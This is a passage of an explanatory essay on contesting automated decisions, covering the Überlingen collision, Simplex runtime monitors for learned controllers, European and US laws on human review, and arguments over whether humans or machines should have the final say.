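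Nowak tested the model on 5.6 million simulated sessions in which he had fixed the participants' moral preferences in advance, and has not trained it on real data. The tests show that the model can recover those preferences, but not whether a tired aid worker with a long queue would notice that a household was in the wrong place.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool for choosing which hiring decisions people should review first. The tool rescores each job applicant as if characteristics such as sex, race and age were those of the advantaged group. If the decision changes, it adds the case to a list for human review, with the largest score changes at the top. Reviewing 5% of decisions in this order found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

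These results look better than they are, because Barach counts a candidate as harmed if this same kind of rescoring reverses the rejection. Someone the system rejected because of another person's criminal record wouldn't count as harmed. The data also came from a census and a set of criminal risk assessments, not from real job applications. The tool could still help a small team use its time well, but it doesn't reverse rejections itself, so any rejection that nobody reviews stands.

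### Two orders over Überlingen

When a dispute lasts seconds, nobody has time to estimate *p* or ask for a hearing, so everyone involved needs to know the interim rule beforehand. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo plane and a Tupolev passenger jet were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. TCAS is conventional software that does not learn from data, but it poses the same problem as an AI system whose advice contradicts a person's. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

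| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's pilot also starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
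| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction three seconds after the advice to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, although they could see it on their left. The Boeing's crew reported its own descent 13 seconds before the collision, after the controller had given his orders.

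The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had given priority to the controller. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The controller ordered only the Tupolev to descend, so under the controller the Boeing would have stayed roughly 1,100 feet above the point of collision. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended to the same height.

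The BFU listed the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre and the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time as immediate causes. It also blamed the air navigation company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. It found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted these rules and manuals differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

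*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) points out that US rules already required pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller. It also describes a warning from a year and a half earlier, in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan contradicted a TCAS advisory. Two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet because the pilots saw each other in time.

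In a passage quoted on a pilots' forum under the title *Investigation Report May 2004*, the BFU argued that the only acceptable procedure was for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. The international rules were clarified along these lines, and pilots must now normally follow the system even when a controller's instruction contradicts it.

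People don't always follow a clear rule. Near Bern in 2011, one of two crews followed its TCAS advisories at first but then obeyed the controller instead, according to a news item reposted by the forum user Squawk7777 (2013). The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### How a Simplex system switches control

In a self-driving vehicle or robot, engineers can let software switch between controllers. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can analyse. It began as a way to try out new controllers safely, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it as the basis for protecting learned systems in operation.

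*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The system works as follows:

1. A neural network, the complex controller, proposes a motor command.
2. A monitor measures the angles and speeds of the pendulum and its supporting arm, and combines them into an instability index. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced.
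3. While the index is below 1, the simple controller could still recover the balance, so the network keeps control.
4. When the index reaches 1, the monitor disconnects the network and the simple controller takes over. The monitor also watches for late commands from the network.
5. The network regains control only when the index has fallen below 0.1.

The index is **x**ᵀ*P***x**, where **x** is the list of measurements and *P* is a matrix that engineers calculate in advance. They choose *P* so that the states with an index below 1 fill as much as possible of the region from which the simple controller can recover. They can't calculate the exact boundary of that region, so they aim for an estimate that lies inside it. As a result, the monitor sometimes takes control when the network was doing nothing dangerous, but an estimate that extended outside the region could let the pendulum move beyond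 recovery.

The gap between 1 and 0.1 prevents constant switching. If the network regained control as soon as the index fell to 0.99, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, which can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, solve this with a minimum waiting time instead. Their delivery robot has to stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement. Its learned controller may act only if

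- the monitor predicts that the robot will still be in the safe region after the proposed command, and
- the waiting time since the last switch to the simple controller has passed.

A longer waiting time makes the switching more stable but leaves the less capable controller in charge for longer.

The first condition requires a prediction one step ahead, whereas the pendulum's monitor checks only the current state. A single bad command could therefore push the pendulum past the point of recovery before the monitor reacts. The pendulum's designers acknowledged this but left out the prediction because computing time was limited, their safety region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The last reason is weak because the monitor exists to handle rare bad commands.

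Engineers also have to trade caution against computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that conditions calculated in advance are quick to check but can become overcautious. Proving each case safe during operation gives the learned controller more freedom, but the proof may not finish in time.

### Needless and missed interventions

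In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to measure the drawbacks of pairing a learned driving model with an overcautious monitor. They made the model drive as if it had not seen a stationary obstacle, and compared three designs. The first had no monitor. The second, an earlier design called *Perception Simplex*, detected obstacles from laser measurements and braked to a full stop for any it classified as critical. The third, their own *Synergistic Simplex*, also used the driving model's estimate of the lane boundaries. For an obstacle in the next lane, it only eased off the accelerator. They ran each design ten times on each route.

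| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | None | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | None | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex stopped needlessly for an obstacle in the next lane in nine runs out of ten. The newer design did so in three. But it relies on the driving model's lane estimate, so the monitor is no longer entirely independent of the system it monitors. Bansal and colleagues prove that the newer design keeps the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection fail independently, and they assume that lane detection works. These assumptions seem optimistic when one network produces both outputs from the same sensor data.

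Neither monitor missed the obstacle in the car's lane, but the test was easy in this respect. There was no traffic, the sensors worked perfectly and the obstacles didn't move.

A monitor can also miss a problem because its switching condition doesn't cover it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated vehicles faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Most of their tests used a rule-based planner, with only a small trial of a learned one. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and road boundaries detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the vehicles completed 44% of their missions, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that checked the mission rules at each moment detected 41% of the faults, but mission success stayed at 44% because the monitor often reacted too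 late. One that predicted the consequences of each command detected 59% and raised mission success to 73%.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of mistake for learned robot controllers. The researchers tested two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements, on simulated tasks. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for some time. After an alarm, the system stopped, reset the scene and tried again. Unlike a Simplex system, it had no separate safe controller.

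| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail if nobody intervenes | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures without an alarm | 12.1% | 48.1% |
| Successful attempts with a false alarm | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays | 1.01% | 0.45% |

For both models, acting on the alarms lost more than it saved. The last row applies the break-even rule, treating an attempt that is going to fail as the wrong decision. For OpenVLA-OFT, *A* is the time saved by ending a failed attempt early, worth about 0.09 resets. *W* is what is lost by interrupting a good attempt and starting again, about 1.24 resets. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if more than 93% of alarms are right. By the published figures, about 66% were.

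The result depends heavily on the failures being harmless. Every failed attempt in the study ran out of time without breaking anything. If each failure caused damage worth ten resets and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the threshold would fall to about 11% and the same monitor would be well worth using. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable in a car can therefore be far too high for a robot stacking blocks.

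The choice of fallback also matters. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a short recovery routine in which the robot paused, released the object if necessary, pulled back its arm and continued. Compared with a full reset, this reduced the added penalty of acting on alarms by a factor of between 3 and 13, but acting on them still wasn't clearly better than ignoring them. Of 66 failed attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, 14 had a point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by carrying on. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the recovery routine. In deliberately weakened versions of the model, however, the routine rescued fewer attempts than carrying on did, so a fallback needs testing as much as the controller it replaces.

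Software agents raise the same trade-off. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used recorded runs of a coding agent to test a monitor that raises an alarm when the agent keeps repeating itself. At a strict setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were right. The strict setting suits an automatic reset, which discards good work if the alarm is false, while the looser one suits an alert to a person who can check first. But most of the recorded runs seem to have failed, so even a crude alarm would usually have been right.

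## Who has the last word

An interim rule applies only until someone settles the dispute. In a screening clinic, that person may be the radiologist who disagreed with the software. In Ruth Hale's case it was a panel at her insurer, and in Arkansas it was eventually a court.

### Six possible arbiters

An arbiter has to understand the case, be free to disagree with whoever made the decision, and have the power to change it. The time and money each case takes limit how many disputes the arbiter can handle. The ratings below are rough because hardly anyone has compared arbiters on the same disputes.

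| Arbiter | Competence | Independence | Power to change the outcome | Time per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional in charge | Knows the person and the case | None, as a party to the dispute | Full on paper | Seconds to minutes | Very low |
| Senior expert | High | Low, often the same department | Full | Minutes to hours | Low |
| Panel | High if members judge separately | Depends on who appoints it | Usually full | Minutes in screening, weeks in insurance | Moderate |
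| Separate unit of the organisation | Knows the rules, reads about the person | Moderate, same employer | Usually full | Days to weeks | Moderate |
| Independent body | Varies by subject | High | Only what the law grants | Weeks to months | Moderate to high |
| Court | Strong on procedure, weaker on medicine and statistics | Highest | Binding, and can reach the whole system | Months to years | Very high |

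The professional in charge often knows things the system doesn't, such as how a patient looked this morning, and can act on them at once. But she is settling a dispute she is part of, like the German radiologists who could reject an AI alert without anyone checking. She may also have less power than she seems to. If accepting the software's recommendation takes one click, but rejecting it takes a written justification and a call to her supervisor, she will probably reject it less often than she should.

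A senior expert helps most when settling the dispute takes skill, such as judging whether a faint shadow is a tumour. She helps less if she chose the software, or if she trained the colleague whose opinion is in dispute, since the two of them may miss the same things.

A panel can cancel out individual mistakes, but only if its members are right more often than not about the cases that reach them. If each of three members is independently right with probability *q*, their majority is right with probability

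3*q*² − 2*q*³

With *q* at 0.60, the panel is right 65% of the time. With *q* at 0.45, that falls to 42.5%, which is worse than any single member would do alone. This can easily happen with disputed cases, which are harder than average. If everyone on Ruth's panel had believed that people who can get out of bed unaided don't need care, adding members would only have made the wrong answer more likely.

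A separate appeals unit sees many disputes and may notice, for example, that forty come from the same outdated form. Its weakness is that it shares an employer, and often a budget, with the department it reviews. The prospect of outside review may offset this weakness, as a US inspector general suggested about Medicare Advantage.

An independent body doesn't always have the power to impose its decisions. Online platforms, for example, may ignore those of the EU's dispute settlement bodies. Courts are independent and their decisions are binding, and in Arkansas and Idaho they could examine rules that affected everyone. But judges are poorly placed to decide how many hours of care a particular person needs, and they often order the agency to decide again.

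Most protocols therefore use several arbiters in sequence. Suppose that 1,000 people dispute a decision, and that each internal review costs 100 and each outside review 600. Sending every dispute to outside review costs 600,000. If an internal unit reviews all the disputes first and settles 600, and the other 400 go to outside review automatically, the total is 340,000 because fewer disputes need the outside review. If those 400 people have to request the outside review and only 100 do, the total falls to 160,000, entirely because 300 people gave up.

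### The law in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human at the organisation intervene, to state their point of view and to contest the decision. The article doesn't specify what that human must know or how long they must spend on the case, and it doesn't bar the manager who ordered the software from filling the role.

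In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording, under which an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the right to human intervention, and the original text applies until any change takes effect.

In 2023 the EU's highest court made Article 22 harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the article can apply to SCHUFA even when a bank makes the final choice.

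A 2025 ruling concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation is less useful for winning a review than for starting one.

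Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

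Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by most kinds of high-risk system a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but no right to have the decision reviewed or reversed. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, and it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter, so it is doubtful that people can make much use of the right before December 2027.

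Together, the two European laws leave a gap. If a bank employs a competent overseer who really examines each output, as Article 14 intends, the decision is no longer fully automated, and the customer may lose her right under Article 22 to contest it. That loss is small if the overseer was careful, but the customer can't tell because she sees only the refusal.

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards cover only solely automated decisions, meaning those with no "meaningful human involvement", so British customers face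 the same gap.

### The law in California, Colorado and Arizona

California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that they apply only if software substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a human knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, a business generally has to let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this requirement if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

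California's test is a decent description of a competent reviewer, but a business that has one before the decision need not offer another afterwards.

Colorado avoids this problem. Its 2024 AI Act never took effect, because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the start date, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027, people have rights whenever an automated output "materially influences" an important decision, even if a human made it. Someone who gets an adverse result may ask for "meaningful human review", which the bill defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must:

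- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the task;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

The bill doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision. It also requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company could argue that a careful review of a small loan isn't worth the expense. Karin Holm's bank had recorded another woman's debt in her file. She could have the debt corrected, but she couldn't demand a correction of the 0.68, because the right to correction doesn't cover predictions or scores.

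Successive drafts of the state's rules added detail. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required companies to disclose a score that was a main reason for the result. A company that couldn't explain how its system had influenced the decision would have broken the law. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October draft presumed that a system had influenced any decision that matched an output the decision-maker had seen. It allowed reviewers from inside or outside the company. It also required companies to pause the adverse result, where possible, while they corrected the data, an interim rule that most of these laws lack.

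The law covers much less than its list of subjects suggests. The list includes public benefits and healthcare, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, in the department's view, the law doesn't apply to state or local governments, and that organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA are generally exempt. The law would therefore not cover a state-run home-care programme like the one in Arkansas, and it might not cover Ruth's insurer either. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* to the law's many exemptions and to its enforcement by the attorney general alone.

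Businesses object to the burden. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules, and counted human review among the obligations with the highest impact. He also complained that the department had published no cost estimate, which is a fair objection because the duty depends on what is commercially reasonable.

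Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026, but the law may go unenforced for a while because the AI company xAI has sued to stop it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI system. This requirement applies even if the patient doesn't object or know that software was involved. But KFF's figures show that insurers seldom refuse Marketplace claims on that ground, so a law like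 this doesn't cover most refused claims.

| Law | Who may contest | Who must review | Can the reviewer reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person significantly affected by a solely automated decision | A human at the organisation | Implied by the right to contest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Nobody | The system's assigned overseers | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person may only ask for an explanation | Nobody | No |
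| UK rules | A person significantly affected by a decision without meaningful human involvement | A human at the organisation | Implied by the right to contest |
| California (from January 2027) | A consumer, if software substantially replaced human judgment | A human reviewer, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | Yes |
| Colorado (from January 2027, enforcement on hold) | A person with an adverse result that software materially influenced | A trained person chosen by the company, where commercially reasonable | Yes |
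| Arizona HB 2175 | No new right, since review comes before the refusal | The insurer's medical director | Yes |

None of these laws requires the reviewer to work outside the organisation. Nearly all of them assume that a human should have the last word, which is contested.

### Someone must answer for the decision

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, defend "meaningful human control", which began in debates about autonomous weapons. They argue that people must have the final say where lives or social justice are at stake, because responsibility must be traceable to a human. If a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, the software must let her change it, and her version must take effect. They would allow a system to act alone in routine tasks such as data entry.

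They rely on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical account of responsibility, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven applied to machines. It holds that a person is responsible for an action only if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that the person can call her own. A doctor who weighs an AI recommendation against the scan before accepting it meets both conditions, while one who clicks "accept" because forty patients are waiting arguably meets neither.

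Such a doctor may still get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, but her job was to watch a machine that almost never required her to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

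In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on abilities people lack. Reviewers are supposed to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes without introducing their own, but the research he reviewed suggests that they generally can't do this reliably. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Officials can point to the human reviewer when someone criticises the algorithm, and vendors can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

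Liu and Xu partly answer this by requiring control to be effective. Under their standard, an overseer who can't understand the system or intervene in time doesn't have meaningful control. This makes their position much more demanding than it first appears. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, Liu and Xu can't support using it for a high-risk decision just because an employee signs the result.

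Colorado tries to write these conditions into law through its definition of review. Requiring training and access to evidence is useful because an inspector can check both. The rule that a reviewer must not default to the system's output is much harder to enforce, since a reviewer who agrees after careful thought leaves the same record as one who agrees automatically. Green would require the agency to show with evidence, before it uses the system, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This seems better than assuming that reviewers can oversee the system, although it could delay useful systems as well as harmful ones.

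Responsibility also may not require a human to decide each case. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice even though no employee had chosen to give it. A hospital could likewise be held responsible for letting software settle certain disputes. This would address compensation, but it is less satisfying when a patient wants someone to explain why nobody listened to her.

### The more accurate side should decide

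Another position, older than modern AI, gives authority to whichever side is right more often about the disputed cases. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians do, and that clinicians who are allowed to override a formula do so too often. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a human decide. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which takes account of due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy.

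When a dispute has only two possible answers, exactly one side is right. If the human is right in a share *h* of disputes, the machine is right in the remaining 1 − *h*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the human should prevail when *h* is above one half. Suppose instead that refusing care to someone who needs it is four times as bad as paying for care that someone doesn't need.

- If the machine would refuse and a nurse would grant, following the nurse is better when 4*h* > 1 − *h*, so when *h* is above 20%.
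- If the machine would grant and the nurse would refuse, following her is better when *h* > 4(1 − *h*), so only when *h* is above 80%.

A nurse who is right in half of the disputes of each kind should therefore be able to overrule the machine to grant care, but not to refuse it. Many written procedures give the same person final authority in both cases, which makes sense only if that person's judgment is very good or if wrongly granting care is about as harmful as wrongly refusing it.

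Meehl himself described a case in which a human should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, so the observer should ignore its prediction. Freiesleben and colleagues would call the broken leg "overruling evidence".

Because of such cases, a mixed rule can be right more often than either side alone. In an invented set of 1,000 disputes, a machine is right in 600 and the nurses in 400. In 200 of the disputes, a nurse can point to a relevant fact that the machine didn't have, and the nurses are right in 150 of those. They are right in only 250 of the other 800. A rule that follows the nurse when she has a new fact and the machine otherwise gets 150 + 550 = 700 disputes right. Someone would have to check the facts, though, because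 nurses who disagree with the machine would soon learn to claim they had new ones.

The approach depends on knowing who was right, and in a case like Ruth's nobody may ever find out. An organisation may then measure accuracy against its own past decisions. If those were too harsh, a system that copies them will look more accurate than a nurse who disagrees with them.

Defenders of the software can reply that if nobody can tell whether the nurses or the software are right, there is no evidence for giving the nurses the last word either, and that the nurses may seem wise only because no feedback exposes their mistakes. This is a good argument against assuming that people are more accurate, but it doesn't show that the software should decide. Where accuracy can't be known, the choice of arbiter has to rest on something else.

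### Everyone deserves an impartial second look

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* provides one such basis. It defines legitimacy sociologically: power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe it is exercised rightfully. Good performance doesn't guarantee that belief. Social media companies gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, but many of those people still questioned why a few firms should set the rules. The paper therefore recommends not only impartial review but also published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it.

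The argument draws on research by psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair. It also fits RAND's finding that people were more likely to call a process unfair when a computer made the decision. On this view, Ruth deserves a hearing even if the insurer's system is more accurate than any panel, because she has to live with the result and the insurer wants her to accept it.

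If legitimacy is defined by people's belief in the process, an insurer could achieve it with a polite reviewer who convinces claimants by listening to everyone and writing sympathetic letters, but changes nothing. The decisions would be just as wrong as before. Green's worry that oversight protects bad algorithms applies here too. Review can also make decisions less accurate, because when most of them are already correct, it can introduce more mistakes than it removes.

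*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* partly addresses the first problem by requiring effective redress. It also discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. It argues that these procedures can make moderation less arbitrary but can't justify Meta's power over public speech. The paper concedes that law can't create trust or replace safety work.

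To protect accuracy, the reviewer could check whether the data were correct, whether the organisation followed its own rules and whether it considered the claimant's evidence, and overrule the system only if one of these had gone wrong. This gives people a real hearing, with fewer wrongful overrules than if the reviewer decided every case afresh. However, some wrong decisions will stand because nobody can identify a flaw in how the system reached them.

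An impartial reviewer needs to be able to tell which case is stronger, but she doesn't have to be more accurate than the machine on average.

### Authority is not correctness

A law or protocol can guarantee that a person decides, but not that the person is right. Tan (2026) makes this point about AI-generated engineering designs in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, writing that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness". A signature shows who may release a design and who will answer for it, but showing that the design will work requires separate evidence.

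In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report's portrayal of the process. If the figures are right, a rule that only a doctor may refuse a claim would not have prevented these refusals, because doctors signed them. Arizona's requirement to review each case individually would have prohibited signing in batches, but a doctor who spends ten minutes on a claim can still get it wrong.

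Tan proposes recording conclusions from checks separately from engineers' opinions, so that anyone reading the file can tell which is which. In a trial run, an AI system wrote a program that produced the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks. A later stress calculation gave favourable figures, but there wasn't enough evidence that a more finely divided model would have given the same answer. The procedure therefore didn't record a pass, and an engineer had to make a judgment. This was a single run of a workflow that Tan had designed, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that it makes engineering safer.

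A benefits office could keep similar records. The file might show that software had checked the claimant's age and address against official registers, and that a nurse had judged her need for care. If the claimant appealed, the next arbiter would know which findings to examine most closely.

Finding out whether the arbiter is right takes more work. An organisation can have other experts recheck a random sample of her rulings, but finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence. Tan, writing about automated acceptance, cites the standard statistical rule that if *n* independent checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An insurer that rechecks 30 rulings and finds no errors therefore can't rule out an error rate of 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to recheck about 300 rulings without finding an error, and the result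 would still depend on the judgment of the experts who rechecked them.

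## When an AI system is the arbiter

Most laws on contesting AI decisions are written for cases where a machine makes the decision and a person reviews the complaint, but sometimes a machine does the reviewing. Software agents that control the same house need to resolve conflicting commands within seconds. An online marketplace has tried using a language model to review sellers' appeals, and in 2026 a camera system reversed thousands of calls by professional baseball umpires.

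### Contradictory commands in a smart home

Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, describe a house with ten AI agents. Seven of them are language models with one job each, such as safety, health, energy or climate. Every 20 seconds they read the same sensor data, and each can send commands to devices such as heaters and locks. If two agents send different commands to one device, an arbitration agent goes through four stages:

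1. If one of the commands comes from the safety agent, that command wins.
2. Otherwise a language model chooses. It receives both commands, the sensor data, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.
3. If the language model fails, the system scores each agent on its past performance, and the higher score wins.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the higher priority wins.

The score in the third stage is

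*S* = 0.6 × *a* × (1 − 0.5*c*) + 0.4*π*

where *a* is the share of the agent's past commands that the system accepted, *c* is the share that ran into a conflict, and *π* is the agent's priority, from 0 to 1.

In an invented case, Ruth Hale lives in such a house. On a winter evening when electricity is expensive, the energy agent proposes lowering her heating to 17°C and the climate agent proposes keeping it at 21°C. The safety agent has sent nothing, so the language model should choose, but its provider is offline. The priorities below come from the paper, and the track records are invented.

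| Agent | Accepted (*a*) | In conflict (*c*) | Priority (*π*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (17°C) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Climate (21°C) | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.713 |

Ruth stays warm. If the scoring had failed as well, the energy agent would have won on priority and the heating would have gone down. Ruth can prevent this by moving a slider from saving energy towards comfort. At the comfort end, the climate agent's priority rises to 0.6 and the energy agent's falls to 0.5.

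The score penalises an agent for every conflict, even one in which the agent was right, so an energy agent that often objects to real waste gradually loses influence. Acceptance hardly distinguishes the agents, because the system accepted 99% to 100% of decisions in the paper's tests. With *a* at 1, the formula becomes 0.6 − 0.3*c* + 0.4*π*, which favours agents with high priority and few conflicts.

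The safety rule is easier to defend, but it also has a drawback. Suppose the safety agent unlocks the front door because of smoke while the security agent tries to keep it locked because of an intruder. The door opens, and no later stage checks whether there is a fire, so an intruder who could set off the smoke sensor could get in.

Rangila and colleagues report that the protocol resolved every conflict and always preserved the safety agent's decisions. The design guarantees nearly all of this, since a procedure that ends in a fixed ranking will always produce a winner and the first stage can choose only the safety agent. The tests took place in a simulated four-room house with 16 devices, and all the language models were versions of Google's Gemini. In some sessions the researchers added seven faults, such as a gas leak, an intrusion and a power surge. Over ten sessions the system accepted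 all 3,916 decisions. The agents' median confidence was 0.90 with or without the faults, which the researchers take as a sign that threats don't degrade the agents' reasoning. But a confident agent can be wrong, and the evaluation doesn't compare the decisions with correct ones. The researchers also don't report how many conflicts there were or which stage settled them, so readers can't tell how well the language model arbitrated.

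### Disputes between agents that trade

Agents in one house serve the same residents, but an agent that shops for one person may deal with an agent that sells for another, with money at stake. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposes a protocol for disputes over these transactions. An agent may flag a problem, but only the person or company it represents may file a dispute. Software settles questions that can be computed, such as whether a signature is valid. Questions of meaning go to a panel of AI arbiters for transactions worth up to $1,000 and to human arbiters for larger ones.

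In Stone's worked example, a business tells its agent to book a hotel in "Portland". The agent books one in Maine for $250, but the business wanted one in Oregon. Tamper-proof records prove what the agent did, but not what the business meant. The panel decides that the instruction was ambiguous, so the business gets $175 back and the seller keeps $75.

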